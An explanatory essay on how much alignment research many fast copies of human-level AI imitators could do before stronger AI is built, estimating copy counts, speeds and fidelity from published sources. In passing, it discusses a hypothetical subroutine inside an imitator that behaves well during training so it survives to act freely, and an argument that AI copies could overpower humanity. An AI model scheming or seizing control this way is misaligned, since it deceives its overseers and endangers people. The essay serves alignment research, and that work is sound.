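# How much alignment research fast copies of human-level imitators could do before stronger AI is built

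## The proposal and the quantity to be estimated

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. When a system is weaker than its overseers, much of this work is reading its output and correcting it. Alignment is harder for a *stronger system*, meaning one clearly more capable than the best human researchers, because its makers may be unable to tell its good plans from its harmful ones and may get no second chance if its goals are wrong. Nobody has yet shown a method that works for stronger systems. Few people are looking for one, and they think at human speed, while several companies are working towards building such systems.

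One proposal is for developers to train AI systems to imitate human researchers, run very many of these imitators at faster than human speed, and have them work out how to align a stronger system before anyone builds one. Whether this is a good plan depends partly on how much research the imitators could finish in time.

### Imitators and reward maximizers

Imitation learning trains a program on a record of what people did. At each step, the program receives the context, which is everything the person had seen and done up to that point, and assigns a probability to each action the person might take next. Training adjusts the program's parameters slightly to give more probability to the action the person took, and repeats this across the whole record. The goal is to maximize the sum of log P(*y* | *c*) over the record, where *c* is a context and *y* is the action that followed it. With enough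 data, no program can score higher than one whose probabilities equal the person's own, so the target is a program that an observer could not distinguish from the person.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the program acts, a person or another program scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more frequent. The score need not depend on what any human would do. In chess, a program that imitates grandmasters will play like them and make similar blunders, while a program that learns from winning and losing can find moves no grandmaster would consider. Programs of the second kind have been far better than any human player for years. An imitator should level off near the ability of the people it imitates. Supporters of the proposal count this as an advantage, since a program with human abilities and habits looks easier to trust than one that will do whatever scores well.

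A *human-level imitator* is an AI system trained to act as a particular human or group of humans would, and about as capable as they are. It will have roughly the ideas they would have had, so any gain has to come from running many copies at high speed.

Current language models fit this definition only in part. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, they learn by imitation on an enormous scale, predicting the next fragment of text that people wrote. Developers then train them further by reinforcement. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learners tied to a purely predictive "base policy" by a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of the base. Jason Wei gives a practitioner's reason for the second stage in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*.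 Once imitation gets a model to succeed sometimes, he writes, "we generally avoid imitation learning", because the model's strengths differ from a human's and it does better to learn from its own attempts. So an estimate of what imitators could do applies to today's systems where it concerns numbers and speed, but much less where it relies on the imitators acting as a human would.

### From policing to research

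Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), a short post on a forum for alignment researchers. He was optimistic because imitators could run much faster than a human thinks and people could make very many of them. To collect the data, he proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and letting them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and whatever happens between keystrokes is the context. A learning algorithm then picks the most probable policy (a rule that turns contexts into probabilities of actions) given the record, and the operators freeze that policy once they are satisfied with it. Cohen assumed unlimited computing power and said that real systems would need approximations.

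In the discussion below the post, he added a rule for unfamiliar situations. The program passes a decision to the humans when it predicts that it would learn a good deal from seeing what they would do, and otherwise acts by itself. This is prudent but slower, because an imitator that asks a person a question must wait for an answer at human pace.

Cohen wanted to know whether imitators could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, not whether they could do alignment research. They might prevent it by forming a "singleton" (a single body with effective control of the world) or by supporting global coordination and policing. The jobs he imagined for them included monitoring computers, hacking, phishing, writing code and managing other imitators. Both of his reasons for optimism apply to research too, though perhaps less well. A thousand imitators can monitor a thousand computers at once,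 but researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, objected in the same discussion that a dangerous system may well come before a safe imitator. To be safe, an imitator has to model people accurately, including their values, while a system can be dangerous with a much cruder model of people. Cohen replied that taking over the world also requires a good model of how people reason strategically. In his terms, if predicting human behavior takes *h* training steps, taking over the world takes *h* + *d*, with *d* much smaller than *h*. If Dai is right, the imitators arrive too late to do any research. On Cohen's count they come first, but only by *d* steps, so a cautious developer would need a lead over everyone else to make much use of them. The dispute is over the *window*, T, which is the calendar time between the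 first usable human-level imitators and the first stronger system.

Later versions of the proposal would use imitators for research instead of policing, and would imitate individuals instead of households. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth, who credits Cohen, proposes training an imitator on one person so closely that it amounts to a copy of that person's mind, with recordings from the person's brain to aid the training. More computing power would then make the copy run faster. Wyeth expects such copies to use hardware less efficiently than ordinary large models trained with reinforcement learning, so he does not think they would win an open race. But he thinks that if the world paused the more dangerous kinds of AI research, people who could run themselves faster, and "100x our alignment research speed", would have a way forward. On his view, governments and companies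 would therefore have to create the time for this research.

The boldest form of the idea comes from an online exchange between alignment researchers. If an algorithm could faithfully imitate some adult, Joe, then people could run a million copies of him at 100 times human speed and have them work together on the risks from AI, possibly including alignment research. The reply was that the imitation might not stay faithful over a thousand years of Joe's thinking, that this approach would give up a lot of capability compared with easier methods, and that people would eventually want a plan for going beyond human ability anyway. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, is skeptical that the imitation would hold up for that long.

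Any estimate of the research that imitators would supply assumes that they are safe to run, which is disputed. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and training strongly favors good ones. They try to rebut six opposing arguments, most of which involve a goal-directed subroutine inside the imitator hijacking its behavior. In the best-known one, the subroutine behaves well during training so that it survives until it can act freely. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subroutine's only useful job during training would be to approve the imitation, and that training would tend to replace it with something simpler that always approves.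 They concede that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on how the network is built. Wyeth suspects that imitation learning with very large neural networks is not safe by default.

### The alignment MVP

Automated alignment research need not rely on imitators. In 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team, argued for aiming at an *alignment MVP* (short for "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use). He meant an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable systems. The term now usually means an AI that can do alignment research as well as top human experts. An accurate imitator of a top alignment researcher would qualify, and so would a reinforcement-trained system that thinks nothing like a person but does the work equally well.

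Leike's reasons were close to Cohen's. A machine no smarter than the best experts could still work faster and try more things in parallel. Researchers in the field already had more ideas than people to pursue them, so such a system would let an organization turn money and computing power into alignment progress. He also saw the main drawback, which is that most of the time spent on empirical alignment research goes into the same tasks as other machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other. Researchers who speed up alignment may therefore also speed up the arrival of the stronger system.

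OpenAI adopted a plan along these lines. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike discussed a new team that would try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. The team planned to first build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level, then use it on the rest of the problem. Anthropic, another AI developer, has since built agents on its Claude models that do some alignment research on their own.

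### Researcher-years and serial years

The natural unit for the supply of research is the *researcher-year*, the work one human researcher does in a year, whoever or whatever does it. Four numbers give a first estimate. N is the number of copies that run at the same time. The speed-up, s, is how many times faster than a human an imitator gets through the same thinking. It compares calendar time with calendar time, so it already includes the nights and weekends that an imitator does not need. T is the window, in years. The alignment share, a, is the fraction of the copies, or of the computing power, that their owners give to alignment research. Then

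raw researcher-years = N × s × T × a

If 1,000 copies run at 10 times human speed for half a year, and all of them work on alignment, they do 1,000 × 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 5,000 researcher-years of work, as much as 500 people would do in a decade.

The total hides something, however. No single copy in the example has had a decade to think. Each has had half a year at 10 times speed, which is five years' worth. If some part of the problem needs one long line of thought, in which every step builds on the one before, then extra copies do not lengthen the line. The second quantity measures this. *Serial years* are the length of the longest unbroken line of thought that fits in the window:

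serial years = s × T

In the example, each copy can do 10 × 0.5 = 5 years of work before the window closes. A theory that would take a good researcher eight years to work through would still be unfinished by then, even though the copies together do 5,000 researcher-years of work. Several copies might shorten the job by splitting it up, but only if parts of it can be done in parallel.

Doubling the speed or the window doubles both the researcher-years and the serial years. Doubling the number of copies or the alignment share doubles only the researcher-years. The rows below, calculated from the formulas for a window of half a year, show how much the two quantities can differ.

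| Copies (N) | Speed-up (s) | Alignment share (a) | Raw researcher-years | Serial years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | all | 5,000 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | all | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | all | 5,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | one quarter | 1,250 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | all | 50,000,000 | 50 |

The first three rows supply the same amount of labor, but few researchers would call them equally useful. Ten thousand copies at human speed are like a very large institute that closes after six months, while a hundred copies at 100 times speed are like a small department that stays open for 50 years. In the last row, the million Joes supply 50 million researcher-years in total, but each Joe gets only 50 years, about one long career.

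These raw figures assume that every copy is a perfect substitute for a researcher and never has to wait for anything. The amount of usable research the copies produce depends on how many of them the hardware can run and how fast, how closely they match the people they copy, how much time there is before stronger AI is built, how much of the work goes to alignment, how far that work can be divided among copies, what experiments it needs, and who checks the results. Whether that research is enough also depends on how much work it takes to align a stronger system.

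## How many copies could run, and how fast

The number of copies and their speed both depend on computing power. A developer that has just trained a human-level imitator controls a very large number of chips and can use them to run copies once training ends. Training takes far more computation than running a copy, so there could be many copies from the first day.

### Why training pays for so many copies

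Language models read and write *tokens*, fragments of text that average about three quarters of a word. To write one token, a model passes the text so far through its network once. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. In training, each token of the training data passes through the same network, and a second pass works backward to find how to adjust each parameter. The two passes together take about three times as much computation as the first pass alone. Training on a trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computation as writing three trillion.

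One estimate puts human thinking speed at 380 words per minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second. At that speed, a person who thought without a break for a year would produce roughly 270 million tokens. OpenAI used as much computation to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as the model would need to write 900 billion tokens. That is about 3,400 years of human thought, so the same computation could have run about 3,400 copies at human speed for a year. GPT-3 could not have done research, but later models learn from much more data, and the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to write a token grows roughly in proportion to the data.

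### Counting copies from the chips

A developer may own many more chips than it used for training, or fewer that it can spare, so it is often more useful to start from the chips:

human-speed copies = operations per second ÷ operations per token ÷ tokens per second of human thought

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that forecasters use as their unit of computing power. Each can theoretically do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Erdil assumes that 70% of this is achievable in practice, which gives 7 × 10¹⁹ for the fleet. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so the fleet could write 35 million tokens per second. At 8.4 tokens per second per copy, that is about 4.2 million human-speed copies, or 42 per chip. This total corresponds to N × s, so the developer could run 4.2 million copies at human speed or, if running copies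 faster didn't reduce the fleet's total output, 420,000 at 10 times human speed.

The figure of 42 is an upper limit because it counts only the time spent on arithmetic. Chips also have to fetch the model's parameters and each copy's working notes from memory, which is often slower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a theoretical calculation to 111 real test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed but only 30% of their advertised memory speed. With those corrections, Epoch AI estimated that the world's 3.4 million newest-generation Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6, a strong open model from China. At 8.4 tokens per second of thought, that is between 60 million and 2.4 billion human-speed copies. However, Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its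 trillion parameters for any one token, and Epoch AI believes it is much smaller than the best closed models.

### Published estimates

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, estimates that the computation used to train an AI able to do more or less any job a person can do from a computer could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The estimate assumes that such an AI would arrive around 2036. It takes the computation needed for training and running the AI from a report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which bases its estimates on comparisons with biological systems. Karnofsky was arguing that this many copies could overpower humanity, so he did not need to consider how many of them could usefully work on one problem.

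A June 2023 forecast of what a large language model would be like in 2030 gave a median guess that it would write 5 times as fast as a person thinks, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. The computation used to train the model would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million, and copies running at 5 times human speed could do all of that work in 2.4 months. The forecast allowed up to 1.2 years for training, and a developer that took that long would need only enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Those chips would take another 1.2 years to do the 1.8 million years of work, however fast each copy ran, so finishing in 2.4 months would require six times as many.

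Two estimates from 2025 look at the year 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) assumes that the leading AI company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. He gets 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in the first quarter, rising to 600,000 at 430 tokens per second in the last. He assumes that people think at 10 words per second (600 per minute), so the copies would be about 17 to 32 times as fast as a person. The other estimate, from a thought experiment that compares imaginary AI companies, is 200,000 copies that match the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast. Its author took the figures from AI 2027 and got similar ones from a separate calculation.

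Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the highest figures for the near future. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the chips used to train a "powerful AI" could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects clusters of that size by about 2027. The system he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so it is stronger than a human-level imitator, but an imitator of the same size would take as much compute to run.

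| Estimate | Target date | Copies (N) | Speed-up (s) | Human-speed copies (N × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | about 2036 | several hundred million | 1 | several hundred million |
| June 2023 forecast | 2030 | 300,000 | 5 | 1.5 million |
| Dean | 2027 | 300,000 to 600,000 | 17 to 32 | 5 to 19 million |
| Thought experiment, 2025 | when research is automated | 200,000 | 50 | 10 million |
| Amodei | about 2027 | millions | 10 to 100 | tens of millions or more |

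In the row for the June 2023 forecast, the number of copies is how many the training chips could run at 5 times human speed. Amodei does not say whether all the millions of copies could run at the higher speeds at once, so the product in his row may be too high.

Three of these estimates date from before 2025, including Amodei's, which repeats a definition from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The June 2023 forecast was too cautious about speed, as models reached its median for 2030 four years early. In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 370 words per minute, almost exactly the speed of human thought. In May 2026, Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 running at about 30 to 35 tokens per second, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60, which is 3.5 to 7 times human speed.

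The forecast also looks low on the number of copies. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI alone had the hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do. Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions is still far above most later figures, largely because he based it on the chips expected in 2036. He pointed out that a later date would make the number larger, so by the same reasoning, human-level imitators that arrive in the late 2020s would start with fewer copies.

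### Speed against copies

A developer can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, but the exchange is not one for one. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters out of memory. The reading takes the same time however many copies share it, so the operator groups copies into a batch and moves them all forward by one token per reading. For a model on a single chip, Erdil gives the time per token as the larger of the reading time and the arithmetic time:

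time per token = max(*p* × *P* / *B*, 2 × *P* × *b* / *C*)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the bytes the chip can read per second, *b* the number of copies in the batch and *C* the operations the chip can do per second. A small model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes 4.8 milliseconds to read on an H100, so each copy can produce at most about 200 tokens per second. With about 300 copies in the batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Fewer copies would use more chip time per token without running any faster. Adding copies beyond 300 slows them all down and doesn't reduce the chip time per token.

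To run the model faster, the operator has to split it across several chips so that each has less to read. The chips must then combine their partial results about four times in every layer of the network, and each exchange takes some microseconds even when little data moves. That delay grows with the number of chips, and past a certain point it exceeds the reading time saved, so adding chips makes the model slower. Erdil calculates that on H100s a model with GPT-4's reported design would reach at most 106 tokens per second, spread over 460 chips, if the operator ignored the price. This figure includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. At the setting Erdil expects providers to choose, given what customers will pay for speed, the same model runs at 61 tokens per second.

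The boldest claim in the June 2023 forecast is that a developer could raise the speed-up from 5 to 125 by paying 5 times as much per operation. It rests on a scaling argument that Erdil attributes to a 2022 piece by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. When an operator splits a matrix multiplication along all its dimensions, the arithmetic per chip falls faster than the communication, so the operator can replace *k*³ copies with one copy that is *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 5, 125 copies become one copy that is 25 times as fast, and total output falls fivefold. The argument leaves out the fixed delay each time chips exchange data. According to Epoch AI's summary of Erdil's study, operators could keep quadrupling speed each time they doubled the cost per token if it were not for that delay. A speed-up of 125 means about 1,050 tokens per second, ten times Erdil's ceiling for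 a model of GPT-4's size on H100s.

Erdil finds that each new generation of Nvidia chips has increased speed at a given cost per token by only about 25%. Dean's figures assume a chip that AI companies have not yet built, with 200 times the memory speed of an H100. He calculates that a company with 1,000 of these chips could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster setting makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts the number of copies 440-fold, so total output falls by a factor of about 15.

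Dean gets 1,350 tokens per second by assuming that the connections between chips cause no delay, and he is fairly confident that more careful modeling would not change his results much. Epoch AI's rules of thumb suggest it would. Under these rules, speed falls with the square root of a model's size and rises only with the cube root of the chips' memory speed. Applying them to Erdil's figure of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters, gives a ceiling of about 140 tokens per second for Dean's model on Dean's chip. Epoch AI offers the rules only for rough comparisons, and they may underestimate the speed here because each of Dean's chips combines the equivalent of dozens of ordinary ones and so avoids some of the delay.

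Specialized hardware can also make copies run faster. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a silicon wafer, reads its memory about 5,800 times as fast as an H100 does, according to Dean. But it holds only 44 gigabytes and costs $2–3 million. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take up a dozen of these chips, and each copy's notes would need additional memory.

### Long reasoning makes each copy dearer

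So far the arithmetic has treated each token as a step in the researcher's thinking. But current models often write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and most of that text goes unused. In one of his estimates, Dean assumes a ratio of eight to one. If an imitator needed eight reasoning tokens for every token's worth of human thought, the 42 copies per chip in the earlier example would fall to about five, and each copy would take eight times as long per thought.

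The first useful AI researchers will probably need many tokens to match a human researcher's work. Larger models learn from more data, so a world that can afford to train a model can also afford to generate a great many tokens with it. One calculation puts the world's capacity at 23 million tokens per second or more for any model it can afford to train, provided that models do not start learning from much less data. If each token were worth a second of a human researcher's time, that would equal at least 23 million AI researchers, far more than the number of human researchers. AI systems should therefore overtake human researchers in total output well before each token is worth that much. At that point they will be making up for weaker thinking by doing much more of it, so developers who count on millions of copies that each need only 8 tokens per second will have fewer than they planned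 for.

Each new token also takes more compute as reasoning grows longer, because the chips have to process it against everything the copy has read and written so far. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 billion tokens per second is for requests that start with 8,000 tokens of text. The figure falls to 6 billion at 25,000 tokens, which is typical of a coding agent, and to 500 million at 128,000 tokens, a fortieth of the 8,000-token figure. Epoch AI treats every request as a fresh start, so an agent that kept its notes in memory from one step to the next would probably do better. Even so, a researcher working on one problem for months has to keep track of a lot of information.

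Current prices suggest something similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine research agents that worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 per agent-hour. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil assumes, each agent used the equivalent of about 11 chips. That is much more than the fraction of a chip estimated above, though the price may include a profit margin and the cost of the agents' experiments.

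### The running example

The thought experiment of 2025 supplies a convenient set of numbers: 200,000 copies, 50 times as fast as human researchers, over a window of three months. For now, suppose that all of them work on alignment and that each is as good as the person it imitates. Then

raw researcher-years = 200,000 × 50 × 0.25 × 1 = 2,500,000

serial years = 50 × 0.25 = 12.5

The total equals the work of 10 million people for three months.

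The speed-up of 50 already includes, besides a copy's writing speed, a factor of 3 for working around the clock and an allowance for copies that coordinate better than people do and hand the easy parts of a task to weaker, faster models. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* measures speed in a similar way. It defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time. The agents do not have to think or write 30 times as fast to meet this definition.

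Without the factor of 3, the example needs a copy to work about 17 times as fast as a person while it runs, or about 140 tokens per second. That is two to five times the speeds that Epoch AI found in May 2026. Coordination and help from weaker models would lower the required speed, while long reasoning would raise it. If a copy wrote eight tokens for every useful one, it would need more than 1,100 tokens per second, which a large model can't reach on ordinary chips. A 50-fold speedup is therefore optimistic for the first imitators. The thought experiment allows that heavy reasoning could mean fewer and slower copies at the start, but predicts that both their number and speed will increase soon afterwards.

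The number of copies is easier to believe. The thought experiment assumes that a fifth of an H100 can match one human-speed researcher, so 200,000 copies at 50 times speed would need 2 million H100s. The human brain may do about as much computation as 0.1 to 1 H100, so a fifth would make the imitators about as efficient as people. Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People* uses current prices to estimate about half an H100-hour per hour of expert labor, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the example would need 5 million H100s. Dean projects that the leading AI company will have an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 15 million by the end of 2027, so either figure would be a large but possible share of its chips. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026, about a seventh of the example's 200,000.

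At $22 per agent-hour, running 200,000 agents nonstop for three months at today's speed would cost about $10 billion. That cost should fall quickly, because a September 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. But researchers will have to compete with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold.

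A later start would increase the example's 2.5 million researcher-years much more than its 12.5 serial years. If human-level imitators arrived a year later than expected, the same money might buy 13 times as many copies. Even if the whole saving came from shrinking the model, under the square-root rule, each copy would run only about 3.6 times as fast. Savings from cheaper chips would increase speed much less.

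## How closely an imitator matches the researcher it copies

The running example reached 2.5 million researcher-years by assuming that a copy is as good as the person it imitates, at every task and for as long as it runs. The *quality factor*, q, removes that assumption. It is the fraction of a human researcher-year that one imitator-year is worth, so

usable researcher-years = N × s × T × a × q

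A copy with q = 1 gets as much done as its original would in the same thinking time, while one with q = 0.5 needs two years of thinking to do what the original does in one.

q depends on the task and probably falls as tasks get longer. The same copy could be excellent for an afternoon and useless over a decade. The imitator is trained on short stretches of human behavior. In Cohen's design people take turns at a keyboard, and language models learn largely from finished documents, which leave out the months of confusion behind them. In the running example, each copy does 12.5 years of thinking. At 50 times human speed, it gets through a year's work in about a week, and no human has worked under conditions like that. The copy would have to extrapolate from the short stretches it was trained on, and it is unclear how far it could.

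### Copying someone who is still learning

Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes debated how closely an imitator would match its original in the comments on *Alignment Proposal*, a plan by Wyeth and Abram Demski called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation. In the plan, a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI system, under rules that should keep the advice from harming them on average. Developers record what the two do together and train an imitator on the record. The imitator then takes the person's place, with a smarter advisor, and the cycle repeats. Wyeth also considers simply running a copied researcher at 10 times human speed. He would find this very promising if the copy stayed faithful over a long run, but he worries that it would be too slow, because the smartest models of the day could probably run just as fast.

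Byrnes thinks imitation can capture a snapshot of a person, but not how that person figures out new things over weeks and months. A person's brain changes as they learn, while a language model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) stay fixed once training ends. He calls the first replacement of a person by an imitator "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities".

Byrnes's test case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose its makers stop training at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. They then train a second network to imitate the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement from beginner to 2500, freeze that network's weights and have it continue the pattern. Byrnes feels very strongly that the second network would not reach the 3500 that AlphaZero itself would reach with millions more games. He thinks the same applies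 to imitating a person's progress from confusion to expertise.

Wyeth agreed at first that the claim about chess was false. When Byrnes asked why human science should be any easier to extrapolate, Wyeth said that he had been thinking of present methods, and that a future imitator could do it if it had the game simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero does. His main answer was that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too.

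The writer Gwern proposed a scheme for Go. A language model could write out a board, with an estimated value for each of its 361 points, in a few hundred tokens. It could then write out 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, correct its estimates of the original position, and train on the corrections. Repeating this would do roughly what AlphaZero does. Byrnes did not object to the scheme, because it changes the weights. He was claiming only that some mechanism has to change them while the researcher works.

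Byrnes's second objection is that if developers add such a mechanism to an imitator, the system after several months is partly a product of the mechanism, so Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe no longer covers it. He gives the example of a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who were kind to the ghosts. If it then learns from the score, it will soon stop being kind.

Wyeth replied that he wants an imitator trained by imitation alone, with better algorithms that copy people over longer periods, including how they learn. It would change its own weights as it worked, in a way it had learned from human examples. He argues that someone will have to solve continual learning (learning on the job, efficiently and indefinitely) before AI reaches general human ability, and that the solution should carry over to imitators. But he concedes that the solution might not carry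 over, and that AI systems might begin to improve themselves before faithful imitation is feasible.

Byrnes has a strong case against a copy with fixed weights. Such a copy would start with what the researcher knew on the last day of the recording and gain only what it could use from its notes. Wyeth has shown that nothing in principle stops an imitator from learning as a person does, but his imitator needs an algorithm that nobody has invented. Byrnes accepts, for the sake of argument, that the plan would work if developers had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one and could search it for the one that behaves like a given person. The million copies of Joe come from this point in the exchange.

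Learning would also make q hard to measure in advance. Byrnes says nobody could know how good such a copy would be at cybersecurity until it had spent a long time studying it.

### How far notes can replace learning

Developers already let models keep notes, the obvious way to make up for fixed weights. In his 2026 post, Byrnes replies that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the world expert they might become after 20 years in a field. He also imagines sealing a large group of brilliant people off from the world. He says future language models might match them over one minute, but he thinks that over 100 years the people would produce whole new fields of science and models with fixed weights would not.

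To explain why, he proposes training a language model on text with no linear algebra in it and then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The model processes its whole context again for each token it writes, using a fixed number of layers. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, so the model would have to work through all the concepts in order within those layers, then do so again for the next token. It would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks. A person who studies for weeks, by contrast, comes to understand sentences that made no sense at first.

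Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment. One commenter thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it would grasp its notes quickly on each reading. The same commenter doubted that automating AI research would require learning at that depth, since statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts and plenty of easy discoveries left. This second point matters more for q. If alignment mostly needs experiments with familiar ideas, a frozen copy could stay useful for years of subjective time. But if it needs ideas as new as linear algebra once was, q will be lowest on the steps that matter most.

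In some experiments, a student network imitates the learning history of a teacher program, and researchers have claimed that the student picks up the learning process itself. Byrnes looked at several of these papers and found no case of the student inventing a strategy that the teacher had not already shown it. As an easy test, he suggests cutting off the record well before the teacher stops improving and seeing whether the student keeps improving. One reader reported a similar test on a toy problem, in which a small network learned to imitate 50 steps of a standard method for choosing among slot machines and was still learning successfully at step 100. Unlike a standard language model, that network carries a memory forward from step to step.

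Wyeth now leans weakly towards a modest fix, in which developers periodically retrain a model on its own reasoning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student is given only the task. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the model can later work without the demonstration.

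This could help a copy keep what it has understood, though the teacher still has to make sense of the demonstration with its old weights. That might be possible if the steps are small enough, because a model that had absorbed matrix multiplication would have less left to learn when it reached eigenvectors. Byrnes does not expect it to work, because he thinks no closed group of language models can invent useful new concepts and get them into their own weights. When a commenter cited a recent success in mathematics as a counterexample, Byrnes replied that the system relied on a proof-checking program to determine which proofs were valid.

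### Abilities a machine cannot copy

Even an imitator that could learn might lack some of the researcher's abilities. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in *Against mimicry* that humans and machines have very different strengths, so a machine that is superhuman in many ways may be completely unable to match people in others. He expects that most realistic systems won't be able to mimic a person exactly in any rich domain, which makes it unclear what they should aim for instead. He gives the example of a robot learning to stack blocks from a person who succeeds 19 times in 20, where the robot is too clumsy to reproduce the successes. If its training rewards it for passing as the person, it may do best by copying the one failure. A research imitator with this problem would copy the researcher's failures rather than their successes.

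Cohen answered this in the discussion below his 2019 post. He wants a training objective that penalizes the imitator for giving low probability to anything the person did, and he thinks an imitator trained this way would learn all of the person's skills that it is able to learn. Under that objective, a robot that put nearly all its probability on the failure would score terribly on the other 19 cases. Cohen attributed the failures Christiano describes to too little data or a poor approximation of ideal prediction. He read the rest of the complaint as a wish for a machine that simply does the task well, and agreed that such a machine would be better than an imitator if anyone could show it was safe.

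Cohen's answer deals with the perverse incentive, but it leaves a gap in q wherever the machine cannot learn what the person does, and a developer may not know where those gaps are until the copies are at work. Christiano was mostly thinking of imitating an "amplified" person, who works with many AI assistants and whose abilities keep growing until no fixed network can match them. His objection is therefore more serious for Wyeth and Demski's plan, which copies a person and an advisor together, than for a copy of one researcher alone.

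### Conditions that no researcher has lived in

A perfect copy would also inherit its original's weaknesses. In the discussion with Cohen, Wei Dai worried that people, and so imitations of people, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. The copies would be in such circumstances, since each would spend 12.5 years in a data center with 199,999 others while three months passed outside.

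Dai argued to Cohen that an imitator asked about its childhood would have to make up memories, and might panic later on realizing that they were invented. An imitator that managed other imitators would also probably suspect that it was one too, and nobody in the training data had ever been in that position. Cohen did not know what computation would produce the memories. He suggested asking what the real people would do if the program called them in to decide, and he did not think well-adjusted people would end up killing everyone, however strange things became. Not killing everyone is much too low a standard for research, because a copy that became despondent or fixated on a bad idea would get very little done even though it harmed nobody.

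Cohen's own design also limits what the copies can remember. The program is much faster than the people who step in when it is unsure, so they have time to review only its last hundred or so actions. It therefore learns to imitate someone who remembers only what is in the notes. Dai pointed out that such a person cannot program as well as a normal one. Cohen thought the imitators could still do most of the jobs he had in mind, but he withdrew the idea that they could learn new skills from a textbook, and a researcher who cannot do that is badly handicapped.

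Wyeth also writes in *Alignment Proposal* that a copied person might go insane because the copying was unfaithful, because the conditions were isolated and unnatural, or because they read the wrong advice. He would prefer to start with a "steely-eyed missile man". He puts the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everyone does everything right, though he thinks the failure would probably happen near human level, where people might recover from it. The 25% is a personal guess about his whole plan, which includes advisors smarter than the person, so it may be too high for plain copies.

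Dai also saw difficulties in imitating humans to speed up philosophy. Part of alignment is philosophical, including the question of what it means for someone's values to improve. Philosophers have settled few such questions, so an imitator trained on their work would mainly learn to produce more arguments of the same quality, and running it faster would produce them sooner. Wyeth runs into the same problem when his copied person must decide whether to accept advice about how to reason. He thinks doing this well depends on progress in "meta-philosophy", the study of how philosophical reasoning works, which Dai has written about.

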